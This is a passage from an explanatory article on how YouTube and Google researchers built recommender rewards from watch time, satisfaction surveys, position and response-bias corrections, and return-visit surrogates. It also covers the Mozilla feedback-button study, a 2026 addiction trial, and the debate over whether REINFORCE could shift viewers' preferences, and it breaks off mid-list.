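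SlateQ took 0.142 seconds to choose a slate from 300 articles, longer than a commercial recommender can usually take. The researchers' own method first narrowed the candidates to 30 percent and took 0.038 seconds, with about the same accuracy. YouTube has far more computing power, but scoring every candidate still takes more computation as the number of candidates grows.

More recent work drops the separate item values. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender for a page that mixes products, short videos, livestreams and advertisements. A single model generates the slate one item at a time, and reinforcement learning trains it on a reward for the complete slate. The model can therefore choose each item based on those already on the page, without assuming that a viewer will pick only one.

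## Asking viewers: satisfaction surveys as a reward

SlateQ accounts for longer-term effects than a myopic ranker does, but its objective is still total engagement, and people can watch for hours without enjoying it much. To learn what viewers thought of a video, YouTube had to ask them. It had begun to factor satisfaction into recommendations by 2015, and in January 2017 it started promoting videos that a model expected the viewer to rate among the best they had watched recently. A report carried by Arab News made the change public that November.

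Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, traced the idea for the surveys to a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but nothing in YouTube's data showed that. He also worried that people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and makeup tutorials were a waste. YouTube therefore surveyed nearly 10 percent of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The system then gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for many different reasons.

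Even with surveys, YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, according to the same report. By then, recommendations drove 70 percent of all watch time, up from 40 percent in early 2014.

### Valued watch time

In his 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow described "valued watchtime". The survey asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts. Suppose our viewer watches 50 minutes of kitchen accidents, which she gives two stars, and a 20-minute lesson on knife skills, which she gives five. Only 20 of her 70 minutes count as valued watchtime.

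Most videos never get a rating, so a model predicts what each viewer would have answered. The engineers keep some real answers out of the training data and check the predictions against them. Goodrow added that the importance of other signals varies by viewer. If someone shares every video she watches, including those she rates one or two stars, the system gives her shares little weight.

Viewers can be satisfied with videos that misinform them. In 2017 Goodrow conceded that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things", including videos that call the moon landing a hoax. A high rating for such a video would lead the system to recommend it, and others like it, more widely. By 2021, when his example was the flat earth, YouTube had separate assessments of video quality, modelled on the judgments of human evaluators, that could overrule the survey predictions.

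YouTube still presents satisfaction as a goal. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube employee Todd Beaupré said in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do. It adds that click-through rate and watch time remain important. "Satisfaction" doesn't always refer to surveys; the "satisfied engagement" that Li and colleagues measured reflects what viewers do.

### How the ranker combines minutes and ratings

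*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a 2019 paper by Zhe Zhao and colleagues on the "Up Next" panel, gives the clearest account of how satisfaction enters the ranking. For each candidate video, their ranker predicts measures of engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and measures of satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals of the recommendation.

The ranker then combines the predictions into one score by "weighted multiplication". The paper doesn't print the formula, but the usual form raises each prediction to the power of its weight:

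score = (prediction 1)^w₁ × (prediction 2)^w₂ × …

Suppose the ranker expects our viewer to watch the compilation of kitchen accidents for 12 minutes and rate it 2.5, and to watch the first cooking episode for 8 minutes and rate it 4.5. If both weights are 1, the episode scores higher, 36 to 30. If the weight on the rating is reduced to 0.5, the compilation scores higher, 19.0 to 17.0. The two videos score equally when the weight on the rating is about 0.69.

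Engineers set these weights by hand, looking for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. With different weights, two systems that make identical predictions could rank videos quite differently for the same viewer. Google has not published the values, so readers of the paper can't tell which system YouTube runs.

The paper's main technical contribution is a network that makes all the predictions at once. Such networks usually share their lower layers among all the tasks, which can hurt accuracy when the tasks have little in common. The engineers instead built several small sub-networks, called experts, and gave each task a "gate" that decides how much to use each one. If fᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, the input for task *k* is

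Σ gᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

where the gate values gᵢ(x) are specific to task *k* and add up to 1. In training, about 20 percent of runs went wrong because some gates ignored nearly all the experts. Randomly switching off experts 10 percent of the time fixed this.

The live tests measured survey ratings and time spent on recommended videos. The table gives changes relative to a small network with ordinary sharing.

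| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharing, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Much of the gain in satisfaction came from network size alone, since the larger ordinary network achieved a 1.89 percent gain. Better predictions improved both measures, so these tests don't show how much viewing time YouTube would give up for higher ratings when the two conflict. A test that changed only the weights would show this, but the paper reports none.

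### Correcting for position

People click on videos near the top of a list partly because they are near the top. A ranker that learns from those clicks will overrate whatever the previous ranker put there. Zhao and colleagues handle this by splitting the prediction in two:

log-odds of a click = u(viewer, video) + b(position, device)

The main network computes *u*, and a much smaller one computes *b*. If two equally appealing videos get click rates of 10 percent in first place and 4 percent in fifth, their log-odds are −2.20 and −3.18. If *b* accounts for the whole 0.98 difference, the main network can give both videos the same score. The live system treats the position as missing and ranks the videos without it, much as the 2016 candidate generator set the age of its training examples to zero.

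This raised engagement by 0.24 percent. Feeding the position directly into the main network lowered it by 0.07 percent, and training the network to ignore position raised it by only 0.01 percent. The split between the effects of position and quality is still an estimate, because videos at the top also tend to be better. Without random experiments, the model can separate the two effects only where similar videos have appeared in different positions.

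### Who answers the survey

Survey answers have their own selection bias, since people answer only about 2 percent of the surveys and do so more often when they liked the video. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues describe this pattern at an unnamed large Google recommender in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). A model trained on the answers alone will overestimate satisfaction, especially for the kinds of viewers and videos that rarely produce answers.

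Their correction weights each answer by 1 divided by the estimated probability of getting it. In the invented example below, half of the 10,000 surveys are about channels the viewer follows and half are about unfamiliar channels.

| | Followed channels | Unfamiliar channels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Response rate | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
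| Positive answers | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Weight per answer | 33.3 | 100 | – |
| Weighted positive answers | 4,500 | 2,500 | 7,000 |

The raw answers suggest that 160 out of 200 viewers, or 80 percent, were satisfied. The weighted answers give 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70 percent.

The weights work only if the model's inputs capture whatever makes people answer. Suppose that among viewers of unfamiliar channels, satisfied people answer 1.5 percent of the time and dissatisfied people 0.75 percent. The same 25 positive and 25 negative answers would then come from about 1,667 satisfied and 3,333 dissatisfied viewers. True satisfaction across both groups would be about 62 percent, but the corrected estimate would still be 70. The model can't detect this error because it has no ratings from viewers who didn't answer.

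A second head on the satisfaction network estimates the response probabilities from features of the viewer, the video and the context. Non-answers outnumber answers by about 50 to 1, so the engineers train this head on equal numbers of each and then rescale its predictions to the true rate. They also limit the weights to a range set by the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates. Like the cap on REINFORCE's importance weights, this limit reduces noise but leaves some of the bias.

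In offline tests, the correction made satisfaction predictions more accurate where response rates were low, without making them worse elsewhere. In a live test, engagement that viewers found unsatisfying fell significantly overall, though the paper doesn't give the overall figure. It fell most among groups of users who seldom answer surveys and rose slightly among those who answer most often.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that random assignment doesn't remove nonresponse bias from A/B tests, because answering the survey is optional in both groups. If a new ranker annoys some people so much that they stop answering, the average rating can rise even though viewers are less happy.

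### What a rating adds to watch time

A largely overlapping Google team added the surveys to the REINFORCE recommender's reward. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues first examined whether ratings contain information that viewing behaviour doesn't, using more than two million interactions with survey answers. Highly rated items had a higher median completion ratio, the share of the item that the person finished. But completion ratios varied widely at every rating, and people who had finished the same share of an item gave quite different ratings.

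Ratings are therefore informative, but they are far too rare to use directly. Only about one in several thousand engagement signals comes with a rating. If the reward included satisfaction only where a viewer had answered a survey, satisfaction would hardly affect training.

An imputation head, an extra part of the policy network, estimates the missing survey answers. It passes the viewer's state and the item's vector through a few layers of its own and outputs the probability that the viewer would give the item four or five stars. It learns from the few interactions with real answers and fills in predictions for the rest.

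The head that predicts ratings uses the state and item vectors that the policy has already learned from abundant viewing data, so it has less to learn from the sparse ratings. The engineers block its gradient before it reaches those vectors, so errors in predicting ratings can't alter the representation the policy relies on. Chen and colleagues did the same with the head that estimates the behaviour policy. The policy first trains on engagement alone, and predicted satisfaction enters the reward only once the head is reasonably accurate.

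### Choosing what the head should predict

Most of the survey answers are positive, so a model could perform well by predicting a positive answer every time. To counteract this, the engineers gave ratings of one to three stars more weight. They compared versions by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen satisfying interaction above an unsatisfying one. Weights of 3 and 5 produced the highest AUC.

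Afterwards they rescale the predictions to match the share of satisfied answers in the survey. That share comes from people who chose to answer, and the paper describes no correction for those who didn't. In the example above, the rescaled predictions would average 80 percent instead of 70.

Time spent on an item predicted its rating less well than the item's identity did, which is a problem for any system that uses watch time as a proxy for satisfaction. Identity, creator and time spent together predicted the rating better than any one of them alone. The viewer's state predicted it as well as those three combined, even though it contained no information about the item being rated. Using all four predicted it best.

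One possible reason is that some people rate generously and others harshly. If so, the head partly learns who gives high ratings rather than which videos deserve them. With a reward that favours high predicted ratings, the recommender would then learn more from the viewing of generous raters than from that of harsh ones.

### From a probability to a reward

Training multiplies the engagement reward by a satisfaction term:

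reward = engagement × satisfaction

The engineers first multiplied engagement by the predicted probability itself, using it as the satisfaction term. This reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule worked better. It multiplies engagement by the probability only if the probability is above 0.75, and otherwise sets the reward to zero.

In the illustration below, minutes stand in for the undisclosed engagement reward, and each video's reward ignores later viewing.

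| Video | Minutes | Probability of 4–5 stars | Reward, simple product | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen accidents | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 | 0 |
| First cooking episode | 8 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Knife-skills lesson | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

With the simple product, the compilation earns the highest reward because its extra minutes outweigh its lower rating. The threshold removes that reward, but it also makes the reward for any item near the cut-off sensitive to small errors. An item with a probability of 0.76 keeps about three quarters of its reward, while one with 0.74 keeps none. The uncorrected response bias matters too, since a typical video would pass at 80 percent and fail at 70.

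### The month-long live test

The live test ran for over a month on a fixed set of randomly assigned users. The paper doesn't name the platform, but the control was a REINFORCE generator like the one Chen and colleagues built for YouTube, with a reward based on engagement alone. The treatment added the imputation head and the new reward. This test measured the effect of changing the reward, which was the same for both groups in the 2019 tests.

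| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement, as estimated by a model | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement, as estimated by a model | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The two main measures come from a separate model that also predicts survey answers. Its inputs and design differ from those of the imputation head, but if it learned from the same kind of surveys, the two models could share errors. Christakopoulou and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in live tests, where predicting satisfied versus unsatisfied worked better than predicting the exact star rating. They suspected this was because the binary prediction was closer to how the measuring model had been trained.

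The real survey answers and the button presses are better evidence. The imputation head was not trained on likes, dislikes or dismissals, yet likes rose and the other two fell. The changes are small, but the treatment altered only one of several candidate generators, and an unchanged ranker still determined what people saw. The team presented the same method and figures at a 2021 workshop, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, so the 2025 publication is not a second test.

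The results leave out total viewing time. Assuming all engagement was either satisfying or unsatisfying, total engagement fell if more than about a fifth of it was unsatisfying, and rose otherwise. With the total viewing time, readers could have told whether Google was willing to accept less viewing in exchange for happier viewers.

### Is this what viewers want?

In the live test, people liked the recommended items somewhat more often and rejected them less often. That is a narrower result than optimizing for what users actually want, which is how Christakopoulou and colleagues present the method.

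The surveys ask only about videos people have watched. Our viewer can't rate the pottery channel that no system ever showed her, or say that she would rather have gone to bed. The head can estimate her rating of a new video only by extrapolating from ratings of videos that earlier systems chose. The data also leave out anyone who gave up on YouTube last year.

Survey questions also come soon after viewing and concern one video at a time. A viewer might give four stars to each of eight short videos and still regret the two hours they took. She might also give three stars to a difficult lecture that she finds useful at work months later. Google has also trained recommenders on whether people come back, which captures slower effects but still measures behaviour.

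The larger limitation is that the reward multiplies satisfaction by engagement. Satisfaction here is mostly a filter, and long viewing still dominates among the videos that pass it. In the illustration above, an hour-long video with a probability of 0.80 earns 48 points, while a ten-minute video with a probability of 0.95 earns 9.5. A video that gives a viewer the quick answer she wants gets no credit for the time it saves her. YouTube could reduce this effect by giving engagement less weight, but neither the engagement formula nor the ranker's weights are public.

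Even so, ratings measure enjoyment better than watch time alone. They show which of the videos people finish are ones they like, and the test shows that a recommender can act on that information.

### Pressing the button

Viewers can also tell YouTube directly what they don't want. In 2022 Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, tested whether doing so makes a difference. Its report *Does this button work?* gives the results of an experiment with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter.

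The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned the volunteers to six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a message that differed by group: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the viewing history. In the fifth group, the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected 30,314 videos.

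The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. They counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model classified the rest of the 163 million. The table shows the reduction in bad recommendations relative to the button that did nothing.

| Message sent | Bad recommendations prevented |
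|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even with the most effective message, 57 of every 100 unwanted recommendations still appeared. One volunteer removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending similar medical stories, such as one about a woman who drank a litre of soy sauce.

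YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez also told Android Central that the study didn't take into account how the system works. The first point is partly fair, because blocking a channel could work exactly as labeled and still fail Mozilla's test, which counts a similar video from another channel as a bad recommendation. Mozilla acknowledges that one click may not be reason enough to suppress a whole subject. But a user who clicks "Not interested" is plainly stating a preference, and a system that mostly disregards it is hard to defend.

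Random assignment makes the comparison between the buttons strong. The percentages are less reliable as estimates for all YouTube users, because people who install such an extension are unlikely to be typical. Tubefilter (2022) raised this point and noted that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's.

The academic study *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found a much larger effect. Researchers had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. The recommendations beside a playing video hardly changed, either when the accounts watched the topic or when the researchers tried to remove it.

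The two results are compatible. The automated accounts rejected the topic repeatedly and had little other history, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose to and otherwise watched as usual. A user who keeps rejecting a subject can probably clear it from her homepage, but an occasional click does little. In the same researchers' survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44 percent didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

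## Getting viewers to return: rewards for outcomes months away

Google researchers have tried to train a recommender so that viewers still find YouTube worth opening three months later, an outcome satisfaction surveys don't show. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the main account in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. They treat more frequent visits as the sign of a better long-term experience, but acknowledge that this is only one aspect of it and that researchers still disagree about the definition.

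The paper's platform is probably YouTube, though the paper doesn't confirm this and describes it only as one of the largest industrial recommendation platforms, with billions of users. The live tests ran on the REINFORCE recommender that the 2019 paper described for YouTube, with the same kind of policy and importance weights, and Minmin Chen and Ed Chi co-wrote both papers.

### Why return visits make a poor direct reward

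The researchers followed two million people who visited the platform only occasionally. After five months, 2.3 percent of them, or about 46,000, had become frequent visitors. Both labels depend on how many days someone visits in a fortnight, but the paper doesn't disclose the cut-offs. Over a ten-month window, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks.

Suppose our viewer is one of the 46,000 and watches 20 recommended videos a week. If the system rewarded her change of habit directly, the reward would arrive after about 280 videos, with no indication of which ones had mattered. For every user like her, about 42 others would have watched similar videos without changing their habits. By then, engineers would also have replaced the model that chose the early videos many times. REINFORCE's first-order approximation ignores how a new policy would change later recommendations,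 so it becomes less accurate as more recommendations come between the video and the reward.

Testing has the same problem. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) points out that a company running a year-long experiment may miss better technology that appears during the year, and that some users may be stuck with a bad algorithm throughout.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for surrogates, behaviours visible within days or weeks that predict the later outcome. A surrogate can be a better training target even when the true outcome is available, because it is less noisy. The marketing study *Doing More with Less* found that companies got better long-run results when they chose which customers to target using short-term signals rather than the long-term outcome itself.

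Recommenders can still be trained directly on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a reinforcement-learning system for user retention at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Kuaishou launched the system fully and reports consistent gains in retention and daily users. Quick return visits are much more frequent than lasting changes of habit, so they provide far more data to learn from.

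### Five candidate behaviours

The researchers compared occasional visitors who became frequent ones with those who didn't. They measured five behaviours in each two-week period.

| Behaviour | How they measured it | Change among people who became frequent visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Number of topics and how evenly viewing is spread over them | More topics, but more concentration on favourites |
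| Repeated consumption | Share of items the person had consumed before | Rose |
| High-quality consumption | Share of items watched beyond a set time or percentage | From under 20% to 46% |
| Persistent topics | Share of topics the person kept returning to | From 15.3% to 46.9% |
| Revisit time | Average time between visits to a given page that included high-quality consumption | Fell for every page |

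The topics are 10,000 clusters of items that people tend to consume one after another. One measure of diversity is entropy:

D = −Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of a person's viewing that falls in topic *i*. An even split between two topics gives 0.69, and an even split among five gives 1.61. Entropy rises both when someone adds topics and when she spreads her viewing more evenly. To separate the two, the researchers subtracted the logarithm of the number of topics, which leaves only the evenness. Entropy rose among the people who became frequent visitors, while evenness fell. They tried more subjects and also settled on favourites.

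Some of these changes are partly due to how persistent topics are defined. A topic counts as persistent once a person has watched more than a set number of items in it. Someone who watches a hundred videos a fortnight can easily have many such topics, which is hardly possible for someone who watches five. The share would therefore tend to rise with viewing even if tastes stayed the same.

### How two of them became surrogates

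To choose among the candidates, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from people's first four weeks of behaviour who would be a frequent visitor at the end of the five months. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among people who had initially consumed similar numbers of items, the figure was only 57 to 63 percent, so general activity accounted for part of the model's success.

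The time between homepage visits was the strongest predictor, with 13 percent of the total importance score, while entropy had 7 percent. These two became the surrogates because they ranked highly across most levels of activity. Choosing the first is rather circular, since it already measures how often someone visits.

The researchers then built each surrogate into the REINFORCE reward in a separate test. For diversity, they multiplied the total reward credited to a video by

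exp[ m · (D after − D before) ]

where *m* is 5 and the two entropies cover the viewer's last two weeks with and without the new video. Suppose our viewer has watched eight cooking videos and two tennis videos in that time, which gives an entropy of 0.50.

| Next video | Entropy afterwards | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| Pottery | 0.76 | 3.65 |

If the original reward were measured in minutes, a five-minute pottery video would earn 18 points and a 12-minute cooking video would earn 10.5. The boost is much smaller for heavy viewers. If she had watched 80 cooking videos and 20 tennis videos, the pottery video's multiplier would be only 1.29.

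The formula multiplies the homepage reward by 1 + *c* if the viewer watches the recommended video and then returns to the homepage for another high-quality view within a set time. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 for *c*, and 10 worked best, so a quick return makes a video count 11 times as much.

This bonus applies whether the video caused the viewer to return or she would have come back anyway. If someone opens YouTube on every bus ride, almost anything she watches will earn it. If all her videos get the same multiplier, it doesn't change how the model ranks them for her, but it gives her habits up to 11 times as much influence on a model that also serves everyone else.

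In the live tests, both rewards led to more visits than the ordinary REINFORCE reward. The paper shows the results in charts, without percentages in the text. The diversity reward significantly improved an undisclosed measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and both gains grew during the test. The homepage reward raised visiting frequency, mainly among occasional visitors, and also increased the number of "satisfied consumptions". Wang and colleagues did not test the other three behaviours as rewards.

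### When a surrogate misleads

The idea of surrogates comes from medicine, where researchers may have to wait years to see whether a treatment works. For a surrogate to stand in for the outcome, it has to capture the treatment's whole effect. In symbols,

P(Y | S, A, X) = P(Y | S, X)

Here Y is the outcome (such as becoming a frequent visitor), S is the surrogate behaviour, A is the recommender the person gets, and X is everything known about the person beforehand. Once S and X are known, Y should not depend on which recommender produced the behaviour.

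This fails if a behaviour predicts return without causing it. In the invented case below, people with free evenings watch a wider range of videos and are also more likely to become frequent visitors, but the variety has no effect on how often anyone visits.

| | Free evenings | Busy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visitors | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Watch varied topics | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
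| Chance of becoming frequent | 8% | 1% | – |
| Varied viewers who become frequent | 96 | 8 | 104 (5.2%) |
| Other viewers who become frequent | 64 | 72 | 136 (1.7%) |

In the log, viewers who watch varied topics are three times as likely as others to become frequent visitors. A recommender that got everyone to watch varied topics would still produce 240 frequent visitors out of 10,000, not the 520 an engineer might predict from the log, because frequent visits depend on having free evenings, which the recommender would not change.

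Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to cause users to return if it predicts return across many random resamples of the users. This guards against chance correlations but not against a hidden common cause. For example, people with free evenings might both watch a wider variety of videos and return more often, so variety would predict return in every resample even if it didn't cause it.

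The live tests provide better evidence. The platform assigned users at random, so the two groups should have had similar shares of people with free evenings, and visits still rose under the new rewards. The new rewards therefore brought people back, at least by the measures used, though the tests don't establish that variety was the reason.

Even a surrogate that affects the long-term outcome can lead a company to overestimate a treatment's effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) gives the example of a company that invests in its customers, where those who receive an investment this month usually receive more later. The later investments improve the long-term result, but the analysis attributes that improvement to the early signals, so it overestimates what a single new investment would achieve. The same problem arises with a recommender, because one that serves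 someone well this week will probably do so next month too. Companies can check surrogates against experiments that run long enough to observe the real outcome. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* did this with two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, and its method outperformed existing ones.

### Exploration that widens interests

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Google study on the same REINFORCE recommender, shows that it matters how a system increases variety. In 2019 the purpose of exploration was to collect better training data, but in this study the purpose was to help viewers directly by finding interests the system didn't know they had.

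They compared two ways of doing this. Entropy regularization adds a bonus to the training objective when the policy spreads its probability over more videos, whether or not viewers like them. The other method multiplies the reward when a viewer engages with a video on a topic she hasn't watched recently. In the live test, the multiplier was 4 and "recently" meant the past seven days. If the reward were minutes watched, a five-minute video on pottery, a new topic for her, would earn 20 points, more than a 12-minute video on cooking, a topic she had watched that week. A refinement also flags these discoveries in the viewing history, so that the network can update its representation of the viewer more strongly after one.

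The researchers measured accuracy offline, along with the diversity of topics in each set of recommendations and serendipity (the share of recommendations that were on a new topic and welcome).

| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary REINFORCE | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy regularization, medium strength | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Reward for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
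| The same, plus the flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

The last three methods give almost equally diverse recommendations, but they performed very differently with real users. Entropy regularization did not significantly improve enjoyment at low strength, and its results were slightly worse at medium strength. The reward for new interests improved enjoyment significantly over six weeks. People also came back on more days and explored more topics, and the difference in topics grew from week to week. When the researchers defined novelty by the video's creator instead of its topic, enjoyment did not change.

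So diversity alone is a poor surrogate. Someone who trained a recommender for diversity without checking whether viewers liked the results could have chosen entropy regularization and gained nothing. Wang and colleagues' diversity reward avoids this mistake because it multiplies the original reward, so a new topic counts only if the viewer engages with it.

Chen and colleagues also report that the flag significantly increased the share of casual users, active on 1 to 4 of the past 14 days, who became core users. The test had run for only two weeks when they reported it, so the result could reflect one unusually active fortnight. Wang and colleagues required at least two such fortnights before counting anyone as a frequent visitor.

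Exploration can also help viewers indirectly by helping good videos find an audience. Su, Goodrow and colleagues found this in a study that split up the catalogue as well as the users.

### Habit or value?

These papers count a return visit as a success because people who enjoy a service tend to come back. Wang and colleagues write that "we imagine users will return to the platform more often" as their experience improves. But people also return out of habit, boredom or difficulty stopping. A woman who spends a minute learning to tie a bow tie and doesn't need YouTube again for a month has had an excellent experience, but the homepage reward gives that video no bonus. If she instead checks the homepage every hour and usually finds something to watch to the end, the bonus applies each time, even if she wishes she checked less.

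In the live tests, enjoyment and satisfied consumption rose along with visits, which is somewhat reassuring because habit alone might not have produced those gains. But the papers don't define either measure precisely, and neither research team asked the people who now visited more often whether they were glad of it. Researchers could ask them some months later, or offer them an easy way to limit their visits and see how many used it. If people wanted to cut back on the extra visits, the increase would be a bad result for long-term value.

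A return-visit reward is meant to produce more frequent use, which some YouTube employees saw as conflicting with another company goal. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of exhibits from federal lawsuits over social media addiction, quotes a 2019 strategy paper in which staff wrote that more frequent daily usage is "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". The passage goes on to discuss how comments and recommendations compete for space on a phone screen, so it may have been part of an argument about page layout.

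Other exhibits describe heavy use. According to an estimate in a 2018 document, about 10 percent of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24 (32 million people) habitually watched for more than two hours a day. A draft from August 2024 listed "prolonged unintentional use displacing valuable activities" among the concerns about teenagers. Neither document isolates the effect of recommendations, and watching for more than two hours a day isn't necessarily harmful.

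The line that attracted most attention, "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction", is much weaker evidence because it comes from a 2012 email with notes on an app for making videos, not on the recommender. According to Newswav, Google replied that critics had chosen "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts". That describes the email fairly, but not the documents from 2018, 2019 and 2024.

### The Los Angeles trial

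A jury in a California state court considered YouTube's design in a separate case in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

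Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, told jurors that recommendations and autoplay lured people onto a "treadmill of continuous checking". Goodrow testified that the aim is to let people watch what they want as quickly as possible. He also pointed to viewing timers and reminders to take a break, according to the news agency AFP.

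YouTube's lawyers argued that it is a streaming service, not social media, and that Kaley was not addicted to it. They said she watched an average of 29 minutes a day over five years (Fortune, 2026). They put her average autoplay time at 4 minutes and 9 seconds, according to Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial*. These figures make constant heavy use unlikely, but a five-year average can hide months of it.

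On March 25, the jury found against YouTube on all seven questions in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026). It decided that YouTube had been negligent in its "design or operation" and had failed to warn users of a danger to minors, and that each was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. Damages totaled $6 million, half of it punitive, and YouTube's share was 30 percent, or $1.8 million.

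The verdict form had no separate question about recommendations, so the jury made no finding on what the algorithm optimized or whether its reward caused harm. A juror could have answered yes because of autoplay, weak warnings or the product as a whole.

The judge refused a new trial in June, and YouTube filed a notice of appeal on July 13, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but not all are succeeding. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against YouTube and other platforms, though that ruling does not decide Kaley's case.

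## Did the system have a reason to change what viewers want?

At an AI conference in February 2019, Minmin Chen, the REINFORCE paper's lead author, called the new recommender YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it was already starting to change how people behaved on the site. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," she said, rather than recommending what they already know.

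The recording had fewer than a thousand views when the journalist Kevin Roose found it, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm*. Roose quoted it that June in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), a front-page New York Times story about a young man who had drifted to the far right while watching YouTube. He called REINFORCE "a kind of long-term addiction machine" that expanded people's tastes to keep them watching. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, cited Chen's remark and wondered whether people in Silicon Valley were "trying to sound like super-villains".

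The remark also has a more mundane, technical meaning. In reinforcement learning, a viewer's state changes whenever she watches something, so finishing her first pottery video puts her in a new state. But Chen and colleagues use the state to represent "evolving user interests", so leading her to a new state can include changing what interests her.

YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but disputed that this was its most successful change in two years. A spokesman said the aim was to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting the system's bias toward popular videos. That fairly describes the off-policy correction but omits the other half of the design, which credits each recommendation with the viewing that follows over the next few hours.

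Karl Higley, an engineer who works on recommenders, replied that the system explores in order to learn. The 2019 paper gives the same reason for exploration and mentions no bonus in the reward for recommending unfamiliar material. But by 2021 Google researchers had tested such a bonus to widen people's interests, so Higley's reply fits the 2019 system better than the later one.

### The dates in Caleb Cain's story

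The young man in Roose's article was Caleb Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia. In late 2014, when he was broke, depressed and politically liberal, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who mixed advice on dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism. Over the next two years, Cain followed recommendations to many right-wing creators. He gave the newspaper a viewing history of more than 12,000 videos going back to 2015. He watched nearly 4,000 of them in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before. The article describes his transformation as complete by election night that November.

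REINFORCE almost certainly came too late to cause this. Google hasn't published a launch date, but Chen's "two years" suggests early 2017 at the earliest, and the paper that describes the system as live came out in December 2018. In 2015 and 2016 YouTube was moving to the neural networks that Covington and colleagues described, which predicted watch time and were myopic.

The article makes this easy to miss, because it describes REINFORCE just before returning to election night in 2016. If the new recommender affected Cain at all, it was more likely in 2018, when left-wing creators such as Natalie Wynn began to appear in his recommendations and helped talk him out of his views. The New York Times credits the creators for that, because they covered the same subjects as the far right so that YouTube would recommend them to the same audience.

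### The argument in general form

The suspicion about REINFORCE doesn't depend on Cain. It rests on four claims:

1. The reward counts what viewers do later, as well as their response to the current video.
2. Recommendations can change what viewers want.
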